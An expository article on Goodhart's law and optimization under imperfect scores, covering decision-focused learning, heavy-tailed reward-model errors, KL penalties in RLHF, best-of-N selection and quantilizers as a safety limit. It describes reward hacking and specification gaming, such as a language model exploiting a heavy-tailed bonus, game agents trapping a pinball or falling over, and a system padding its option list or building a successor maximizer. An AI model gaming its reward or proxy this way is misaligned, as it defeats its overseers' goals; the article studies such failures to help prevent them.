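Benchmarks usually report *normalized regret*, the total extra cost as a share of the lowest possible cost. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) uses it for shortest paths, portfolios and the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items within a limit). In the road example, normalized regret is 400% for the least-squares line and zero for the two lines that cross at 0.9. Normalized regret doesn't include the predicted cost, so these benchmarks can show whether decisions improve but not whether disappointment falls.

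Many of these tests also favor decision-focused learning by design. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) fits linear models to costs that follow a sixth-degree polynomial, in tests on shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems. The paper describes this setup as common because it shows that the method can achieve low regret even with a wrong model. Good results on such tests give little evidence of how the method compares with a flexible model trained for accuracy.

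Recent tests mostly agree with the theory. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, an August 2026 paper, tested cautious decision rules, which guard against errors in the predicted costs, on transport problems. It compared using the cautious rule during training with training on ordinary SPO+ and adding the caution afterwards. With a correct linear model and 50 decision variables, the two methods did about equally well. In larger problems with nonlinear costs, training with the cautious rule led to better decisions but less accurate predictions. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), in which the predictor learns from each decision before making the next, likewise found that training on the decision gave lower decision costs but higher squared error than training for accuracy.

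The main practical drawback is computing time. SPO+ has to solve an optimization problem each time it trains on a record. With 1,000 records, 50 passes through the data and a tenth of a second per solution, this takes about 83 minutes, while least squares doesn't have to solve the problem at all during training. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) compared SPO+ and QPTL, another method that solves the problem repeatedly, with a new method that solves it rarely. On the larger matching and knapsack problems, QPTL reached the lowest regret, but only by a modest margin and after roughly 100 times as much training time as the new method needed to get close to its best result. A version of the new method that solved each problem only once trained almost as fast as the two-stage method and still achieved low regret.

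*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) offers another shortcut. It shows that one can compute the gradient of regret from the ordinary squared-error gradient by removing the part of the prediction error that doesn't affect the decision.

The best real-world evidence comes from a health program in India, which Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decisions and Deployment*. The nonprofit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone only a few of the women each week. A neural network predicts how likely each woman is to start or stop listening with and without a call, and a formula turns these probabilities into a priority score.

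The trial randomly divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group received no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called the 300 women with the highest priority every week for six weeks. The two-stage network learned to predict listening accurately. The decision-focused network learned to maximize the listening that its call schedule would have achieved, as estimated from past records of women called under a different schedule.

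| Group | Fall in listening, summed over the weeks | Reduction compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,765 | – |
| Two-stage | 1,584 | 10% |
| Decision-focused | 1,205 | 31% |

The comparison uses what the women did, so an inflated forecast can't explain the result. Both groups received the same number of calls, so the main difference was which women were called. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, because in an earlier seven-week pilot with 23,003 women, a two-stage system reduced the fall in listening by 32% compared with no calls, about as much as the decision-focused system did in the later trial.

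## When does selecting harder on an imperfect score stop paying?

Training a predictor on decisions can make its errors less harmful but doesn't eliminate them, so anyone who ranks options by an imperfect score still has to decide how selective to be. A higher threshold for accepting options raises the average score of those accepted, partly because they are better and partly because the score overestimates them by more. Whether their average true value also keeps rising depends on how common extreme errors are and whether the errors are related to true value.

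With independent normal errors, expected true value rises by the reliability r for every extra unit of score, however high the score already is. Stricter selection therefore always helps, though expected true value rises by less than the score does.

Researchers often discuss this question as *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a 2018 classification, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call the effect just described *regressional*, because choosing high scores also chooses errors that inflate the score. In their *extremal* type, the relationship between score and value is different at extreme scores than at ordinary ones.

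### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are far more common under some distributions than others. Under a normal curve with a standard deviation of one, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million cases and an error above 10 almost never. Under a *power law* in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x above 1), an error above 5 occurs once in 125 cases and an error above 10 once in 1,000. Formally, a tail is heavy if it eventually lies above every decaying exponential curve.

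Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and an option scores above 20. An ordinary option, worth 0, needs an error above 20 to score that high, and an excellent one, worth 3, needs an error above 17. If errors are normal with the same spread, the excellent option is more than 10²⁴ times as likely to score above 20. If errors follow a power law, it is only 1.6 times as likely (1 in 4,913 against 1 in 8,000). Ordinary options are far more common, so nearly all scores above 20 then belong to ordinary options with huge errors. The excellent option is only 5% more likely to score above 200, and a score that high is almost no evidence of true value.

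Exponential errors are the borderline case. Each extra unit of size makes an error less likely by the same factor, so the excellent option's advantage is the same at every high score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies options whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table uses that set-up with three kinds of independent error. All three have a standard deviation of 0.087, so the score has a reliability of 0.92 in every column. The power-law errors exceed x with probability (0.1/x)³.

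| Share of options selected | Average true value, normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

With power-law errors, the true value of the selected options peaks when about 8% are selected, then falls back towards the average of all options as selection gets stricter. Someone who tested the score only on the top half or the top tenth could hardly tell the three columns apart.

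El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit would be the top 48%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule seems much too strict. In the table, the correlation is 0.96, so the rule sets the limit at the top 30%, but stricter selection keeps helping until the top 8%.

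Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average falls back to that of an option picked at random, given a technical condition that common heavy-tailed distributions meet. When both tails are heavy, the outcome depends on which is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show for power laws that if the true values have the heavier tail, the score becomes an almost perfect guide among the top options.

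Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a single formula for true values that have an upper limit. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. As the score rises, the expected true value v approaches

E[v·e^(λv)] / E[e^(λv)],

where the averages are over all options. For normal errors λ is infinite, and the formula gives the highest possible value. For power laws λ is zero, and it gives the plain average. The exponential errors in the table have a λ of 11.5, which gives 0.91.

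These results are limits, and it can take a lot of selection to get near them. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which is heavy-tailed but gets closer to the normal as a parameter called the degrees of freedom rises. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value of the best-scoring candidate rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased to 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although by the theorem it must eventually fall. So heavy-tailed errors alone don't show that selection has gone too far.

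### Why a penalty on distance may not help

These results matter for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models. Developers first train a *reward model* to score answers as people would, then adjust the language model to get high scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the language model maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence,

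where β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P is an output's probability under the new model and Q its probability under the original. The hope is that a model that stays close to the original won't find the outputs that the reward model badly overrates.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's scores follow a power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. A new model behaves the same way, except that 1% of its outputs score above 1,000. Its average score is about 15 points higher, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If one output in 100,000 scores above a million instead, the average is again about 15 points higher, but the divergence drops to 0.0003. By making the exceptions rarer and more extreme, a model can reach any average score with almost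 no penalty, while the quality of nearly all its outputs stays the same. If the scores followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of one, raising their average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without bound when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, provided that true values have no upper limit.

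The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training will find them. To test whether it could, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The model ended up writing mostly "the", with scores above a billion. They note that capping the scores would prevent this. But a cap can distort the goal, for example by making a stock-trading program's score insensitive to very large gains and losses.

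Another option is to use a different penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a special case and can penalize a model much more heavily than KL divergence does for making very rare outputs common. In the example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as the exceptions get rarer and more extreme, while the KL divergence falls.

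### Errors that depend on true value

Light tails offer much less protection if the size of the errors depends on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. The errors average zero at every true value, and their tails are light. But as selection gets stricter, the average true value rises to 0.74 for the top-scoring third of options, then drops to 0.31 for the top 3%. If the errors were normal with the same overall variance but independent of true value, the top 3% would average about 1.2.

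As selection gets stricter still, the average climbs slowly towards 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state. Very high scores come almost entirely from the options that have errors. Among those, an option worth 1 needs a smaller error than the others to reach a given score, and with normal errors that advantage grows with the score. The example still supports their point, because true values have no upper limit, yet even the strictest selection can't get an average above 1.

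Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for true values in a limited range. If the errors are normal and their variance is largest at one true value, extreme selection leads to that value, whether it is good or bad. If bad options have the noisiest scores, selecting hard enough does worse than choosing at random. In their simulations of this case, a score with 83% ranking accuracy still failed this way.

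*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same idea to answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose half the answers are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score above | Share of answers selected | Share of selected answers that are right |
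|---|---|---|
| (no threshold) | 100% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 67% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7% |

Under mild selection, the result depends mostly on how far apart the average scores of right and wrong answers are, but as selection gets harder, the difference in the spread of their scores matters more. Right answers score higher on average, so a check of typical answers would suggest that the score works.

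*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training on human preferences. It splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, and gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability before training.

Selecting harder can lower the average true value of the selected options even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the errors have heavier tails for worse options and the average falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

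### Weak, strong and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when selecting harder on the score becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. They distinguish the two by the correlation between score and true value among the top options, which goes to zero in the weak case and turns negative in the strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep both names but redefine them by what happens to true value, and add a *benign* case.

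| | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (not used) | The correlation goes to zero, but average true value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The correlation goes to zero | Average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The correlation turns negative | Average true value falls to its minimum |

The change in definition matters when reading the two papers together. Independent normal errors are a very weak case under the first definition and benign under the second. The correlation between score and true value among the top options goes to zero only because their scores are so close together that the differences reveal little. Power-law errors with evenly spread true values are strong under the first definition, because selecting harder eventually does harm, but only weak under the second, because true value falls back to the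 average rather than the minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main aim is to drop the assumption that errors are independent of true value. They first let the two follow a joint normal distribution. If true values have variance a, errors have variance b and their covariance is c, then at high thresholds the average true value rises with the threshold at the rate

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c is zero, this is the reliability r. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. But they assume that true values vary more than errors, which guarantees that a + c is positive. If errors vary more, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the rate is −0.25, so stricter selection does harm from the start. A joint normal distribution also can't represent errors that vary more for some true values than for others, and such errors cause the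 trouble in the examples from Kwa and Yano and their colleagues.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, true values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and errors have a power-law tail, with large errors occurring mostly when the true value is small. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls to zero, the minimum, so the case is strong under their definition. They report that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which seems to contradict the usual rule. This happens because they measure selection by the threshold, and a given high threshold admits fewer options when errors are lighter-tailed. If selection is measured by the share of options selected, the fall is the same in the limit however heavy the tail is. The average true value of the selected options is then roughly equal to the share selected, so the top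 one in 1,000 are worth about 0.001 on average.

### What the tails look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models. One scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the other scored both random strings and 16,000 answers written by a language model. The scores mostly looked roughly normally distributed, although the second model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but found none of the exceptions the theorem requires, which would raise the average score substantially at a small KL divergence. Using the best string they found for 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

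Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, and if those errors were independent of true value, selecting harder would be safe. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, because the outputs a reward model overrates most may have features people dislike. They also mention that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2023 study might have had them.

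Newer measurements support the explanation based on dependence. Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance, as in the example above. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) likewise found that a mixture of two normal curves described the scores for a single prompt reasonably well. The highest scores in such a mixture usually come from the curve with the larger variance, so hard selection can do harm even without heavy tails.

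*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails that range from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but "heavy" has a different meaning there than in the work of Kwa and colleagues. The scores in *Best-of-Tails* have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to it. The results therefore don't conflict.

Gui and colleagues directly measured how score relates to correctness. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt, and compared the four top-scoring answers with all 32. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were right at least as often as the average answer. They were right less often in the other six, all of which involved writing code. The spread of the top scores alone was no better than chance at predicting where less selection would help. Score distributions like the ones Kwa and colleagues measured therefore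 support only limited conclusions unless the answers are checked too.

Even checking the selected answers doesn't show how stricter selection would perform. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores can change the average result of picking the best of 100 candidates by at most 1% of the range of true values. A developer could run a best-of-100 test many times without noticing a flaw that would ruin a search through a million candidates.

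Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how hard they optimize, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of such a system, so nobody can know the tails of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. This seems right for goals that people can't check. Their claim that the strong case is a plausible default is less well supported, because the theorems cover only particular distributions and most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested showed no harm. People who can check the answers can find the turning point within the range they test, but otherwise they have to guess where to set the limit, and setting it too strictly gives up real value.

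## How much true value does a quantilizer give up?

People who can't check the selected options need a limit on selection that works without knowing the tails of the error distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit, the quantilizer, in 2015. The worry was that a capable AI system would pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that is given the task of making money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

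A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives each option a a probability D(a), and a fraction q. It ranks the options by estimate and works down from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of these options, each with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q.

All other options have probability zero. If the last option would take the total above q, it gets only the remaining probability. When q is 1, the quantilizer matches the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes argmax over the options that D allows.

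Suppose each option also does some harm c(a) that the estimate leaves out. No option is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so if c(a) is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

For example, if the average hidden harm from ordinary human choices is $1,000, the average from a 10% quantilizer is at most $10,000, and from a 1% quantilizer at most $100,000. The harm reaches these limits when all of it comes from the top-ranked options. The proof needs no assumption about how large or how rare the harms are, so it also covers heavy tails and errors that depend on true value.

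Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average estimate. A rule that made some option more than 1/q times as likely as before would break the guarantee whenever that option was the only harmful one. The highest average estimate within this limit comes from making the top-ranked options 1/q times as likely, as a quantilizer does.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, applies the same reasoning to disappointment. If the estimates are off by at most c on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer's average disappointment is at most c/q. A designer who can tolerate an average disappointment of d can therefore set q to c/d.

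How much true value a quantilizer gives up depends on the errors in the model's estimates, and two examples with 1,000 options lead to opposite conclusions.

### When every estimate is equally reliable

Suppose the 1,000 options are equally likely under the base distribution. Their true values are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and the estimates have independent normal errors, also with variance 1. The reliability r is then 1/2, and the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

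The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the option argmax picks has an average estimate of 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. The top fraction q of a standard normal curve averages φ(z)/q, where z is the point that a fraction q of the curve exceeds and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average is 1.755 and the quantilizer's pick has an average estimate of 2.48. True values are half of the estimates on average.

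| | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10% quantilizer | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Cost of quantilizing | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Cost as a share of argmax's lead over the base average | 46% | 46% |

Quantilizing gives up half as much true value as the model predicts, but the loss is the same percentage of the optimizer's lead over the base average, because errors inflate both rules' leads in the same proportion. Whether the absolute loss or the percentage matters depends on the decision. Suppose quantilizing also prevents side effects that would do 1.5 units of harm. It is then worthwhile because the true loss is only 1.05 units, although the modelled loss of 2.10 units would suggest otherwise.

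Near the top of the ranking, a higher rank is only weak evidence that an option is truly better. Given the estimates, each option's true value is normally distributed around its posterior mean with variance rσ_X², which is 1/2 here, so the difference between two options' true values has variance 1. An option whose estimate is 0.2 below the highest has a posterior mean 0.1 lower, and its chance of being truly better is Φ(−0.1), or 46%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. An option 1 unit below the highest estimate still has a 31% chance. An option drawn at random from the top tenth is truly better than the top-ranked one about one time in six.

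The example also illustrates Taylor's optimality result. Drawing ten options at random and keeping the one with the highest estimate makes no option more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw, so this rule has the same guarantee as the 10% quantilizer. But the option it keeps has an average estimate of only 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09.

### When a few estimates are very noisy

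Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 options have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and everything else stays the same. The estimates for these ten have a standard deviation of √101, or 10.05, and a reliability of 1/101. The highest of the ten averages 1.54 × 10.05 = 15.5, and it ranks first overall about 98% of the time. Argmax therefore picks an option with an average estimate of about 15.5, but its average true value is only

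0.98 × (15.7/101) + 0.02 × 2.4 ≈ 0.2.

The second term covers the rare cases in which an ordinary option wins.

For the quantilizer, the lowest estimate in the top tenth is about t = 1.84. The average estimate of the options above it is

[0.99 × 1.41 × φ(t/1.41) + 0.01 × 10.05 × φ(t/10.05)] / 0.1 ≈ 2.8.

To get the average true value, we multiply the first term in the brackets by 1/2 and the second by 1/101, which gives 1.2. Only about four of the top 100 options are noisy, so they hardly affect a random draw.

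According to the model, quantilizing costs 12.7 units. In reality it *gains* 1.0. The table shows what happens with other values of q.

| Options the rule draws from | Equal errors: estimate | Equal errors: true value | Ten noisy options: estimate | Ten noisy options: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Top 2% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
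| Top 1% | 3.7 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Top option only | 4.6 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 0.2 |

Stricter selection always raises the true value when errors are equal. With ten noisy options, the true value peaks when q is about 2% and has fallen to 0.8 when q is 0.5%. In both cases the estimates keep rising as selection gets stricter, so they can't be used to locate the peak.

These figures assume that the analyst ranks options by their raw estimates. An analyst who knows which ten options are noisy can divide those ten estimates by 101 and the others by 2 to get posterior means, then choose the option with the highest. That option is worth 2.3 on average, more than either argmax or the quantilizer achieves using raw estimates. Drawing from the top tenth of the *corrected* ranking would yield 1.24 on average, so quantilizing would again give up about 1.05, but this time the model would predict the loss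 correctly.

Knowing that one option in a hundred is this noisy helps even without knowing which ones are. Ordinary options almost never have estimates above 6, so an option with a very high estimate is probably noisy. The expected true value therefore peaks at 1.9, for an estimate of 4.3, and falls below 0.1 for an estimate of 8. Picking the option with the highest expected true value, usually one with an estimate near 4.3, yields about 1.9.

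But the correction has to be roughly right. Suppose the analyst knows which options are noisy but thinks their errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10. The analyst then divides the noisy options' estimates by 5 instead of 101, and a noisy option still ranks first about three quarters of the time. The top-ranked option is worth about 0.75 on average. A draw from the top tenth is worth 1.2 on average, whether the analyst uses this faulty correction or none, so the quantilizer is the better choice for someone who can't estimate the error sizes well.

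A reader's comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on LessWrong, suggests skipping the very top and drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile. This would do worse in both examples, with a true value of about 0.9 instead of 1.2. The skipped top 5% contains most of the best ordinary options, and only about 8% of it is noisy even when there are ten noisy options.

Argmax can do better than a quantilizer even when errors are large. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, true values have variance 1 and each score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. With 1,000 options, argmax picks the best of the 500 or so overrated ones, which has an average score of 13.04 and an average true value of 3.04. A 10% quantilizer draws from the best fifth of the overrated options, which have an average score of 11.40 and an average true value of 1.40. Both picks are overrated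 by exactly 10, so the quantilizer gives up 1.64 in true value, the same as in score. Correcting the scores would let argmax choose from all 1,000 options, but would raise the average true value of its pick only to 3.24.

### When the guarantee is the best available

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the part of value missing from the estimate can only be harmful. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In this model, an option's true value is its estimate plus a hidden value, and the designer knows only that the hidden value averages at least −k over a set of human demonstrations. The rationale is that a teacher may forget to mention something in the instructions but will usually still show it when doing the task.

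Carey then looks for the rule with the best guaranteed average true value.

| Hidden value of each option | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | Its average estimate − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c | Argmax or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest estimate − c, or base average − k |
| No limit either way | Imitation | Base average − k |

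In the equal-error example, the estimates average 4.58 for argmax, 2.48 for the 10% quantilizer and 0 for imitation. Suppose k is 0.1 and hidden values can't be positive. The 10% quantilizer then guarantees 2.48 − 0.1/0.1 = 1.48, and imitation guarantees −0.1. Argmax makes its chosen option 1,000 times as likely as it is under imitation, so it guarantees only 4.58 − 0.1 × 1,000, or about −95. The best choice of q is about 14%, which guarantees 1.53.

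If hidden values can be as high as 1, the 10% quantilizer's guarantee drops to −7.5. The average of −0.1 could now include large harms offset by many small benefits, and the quantilizer might keep the harms without the benefits. The best q rises to 73%, which guarantees only 0.13. MIRI mentions a related weakness that Taylor identified: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value.

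Argmax does better instead if the limit is on how low any hidden value can be. If none is below −3, argmax guarantees 4.58 − 3 = 1.58. The 10% quantilizer guarantees only 2.48 − 3 = −0.52, because every option it might draw could have a hidden value of −3, with higher hidden values among the options it never draws offsetting these in the average.

If errors have no limit in either direction, every rule except imitation could do arbitrarily badly. Normal errors have no such limit, so in both examples above only imitation has a guarantee. But guarantees describe the worst case, and typical results can be very different. In those examples, imitation gets a true value of zero and the 10% quantilizer gets 1.2.

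### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a proxy that a program could exploit.

| Game | Proxy | True goal | What the optimizer did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
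| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely | 380 |

The optimizers were reinforcement-learning programs that learned to maximize the proxy. The imitators were neural networks that learned to copy all the demonstrations, and the quantilizers were similar networks that learned to copy only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. Carey reports results for quantilizers that used the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 1% of demonstrations, with five training runs for each.

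The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the optimizer in all three games. In Hopper, only the 1% quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The quantilizer did best in Hopper, where the human players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better. The theory would suggest Video Pinball instead, because it is the only one of the three games in which hidden value has an upper limit, and so the only one in which the quantilizer has a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas the programs had only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly. The size of the samples may matter a good deal, since the top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, stricter selection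 didn't clearly raise the proxy score, so the networks may have failed to learn what distinguished the best demonstrations.

Carey also chose games in which maximizing the proxy was known to go wrong or could easily do so, which made these optimizers easy to beat. The results support using human demonstrations when the proxy is bad, but give only weak evidence for selecting among those demonstrations.

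### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee caps expected harm at a multiple of the harm the base distribution already does, so a quantilizer's safety depends on that distribution. One objection is that a quantilizer is little more than an optimizer with a short output. Picking one option out of 1/q takes log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.3 bits for the top tenth. If the base distribution consists of random strings of instructions, a plan that takes n bits to write down has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ then achieves about as high an estimate as an optimizer that can choose any n-bit plan, and is presumably about as dangerous.

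The objection seems right for random instructions. Nearly all random commands to a robot's motors would leave it twitching on the floor, so q would have to be tiny before the robot did anything useful. With q that small, the quantilizer could also find harmful plans of the same length. But the objection is much weaker when the base distribution comes from people. Suppose people steering the robot by joystick make coffee half the time. A 25% quantilizer that ranks their attempts correctly would always make coffee, with only two bits of selection.

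In practice, a program would have to learn to predict what people do. A near-perfect predictor might assign nearly all its probability to one action, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A worse predictor would give it more options, but some of them would be the predictor's mistakes, and the quantilizer favors mistakes that score well.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyzes a similar problem for systems that maximize a reward while keeping a low KL divergence from a learned imitation of people. For a quantilizer, this divergence is exactly log(1/q), or 2.3 for the top tenth. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner, whose predictions of what people would do in a new situation always remain somewhat uncertain. After some simple unprecedented event, it therefore gives some probability to simple behavior that no person would choose, including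 behavior that maximizes the reward. If the reward-maximizing behavior had a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do nothing else. More training on human behavior hardly helps, because the safe divergence grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

The same paper still prefers KL divergence to *total variation distance*, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are. A 1% limit on total variation would let the system take the highest-scoring action 1% of the time, even if no person ever would. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out actions that are impossible under the base distribution, and so does a quantilizer.

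Another danger is that the AI system could influence the list of options. A parent commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers* compares this to children who earn points for trying new foods and argue that a trivial change makes an old food new. A system could likewise propose thousands of slight variations on one dangerous plan until they filled the top tenth. The reply in the comments is that the options should come from a separate model of what trusted people would do, so that the ranking system can't add to them.

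Opinions differ on how hard a quantilizer would be to build. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Commenters on the LessWrong introduction think a language model could serve as the base distribution today. A developer would sample many answers, score them, find the cutoff for the top tenth, and then keep sampling until an answer exceeded it. This takes about ten samples per answer for the top tenth but a million for the top millionth. For small values of q, the developer would need to train a model to produce such answers directly. An author at Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

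### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers a single decision. If a system quantilizes each of 20 decisions separately with q = 1/2, it can make a particular sequence of actions about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the base distribution. This doesn't matter if each action does its own harm, because the total expected harm is still at most twice that of the base distribution. But a series of stock trades can cause a crash even if each trade would be harmless alone.

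The system could instead quantilize once over complete 20-step plans. This keeps the factor at 2 but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose the estimates for each step are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top half at every step then raises the total estimate by 16 on average, compared with 3.6 for choosing from the top half of complete plans.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions by penalizing departures from the base distribution. Its algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time, which stays manageable as the problem grows, so quantilizing over time isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. The weak point is the assumption that harms at different steps are independent, which rules out harms like the crash.

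A quantilizer might also hand its work to another system. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely than other goal-seeking systems to build a maximizer, provided that people rarely would. The guarantee supports this, since quantilizing multiplies the probability of building one by at most 1/q. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. The two points are compatible, but the bound gives little assurance if the system gets many chances to build a successor.

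### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as a designer turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example with ten noisy options, going from the top 10% to the top 2% raises true value, but going to the top 0.5% more than undoes the gain, and a designer who sees only the estimates would still keep lowering q.

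The formula q = c/d doesn't solve this, because using it requires knowing the average error under the base distribution, and because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. In the same example, estimates are too high by 0.43 on average, counting underestimates as zero. The formula therefore bounds the 10% quantilizer's disappointment at 4.3, but the actual disappointment is 1.6. Guaranteeing a disappointment of at most 1.6 would require setting q at 27%, which gives a true value of only about 0.9.

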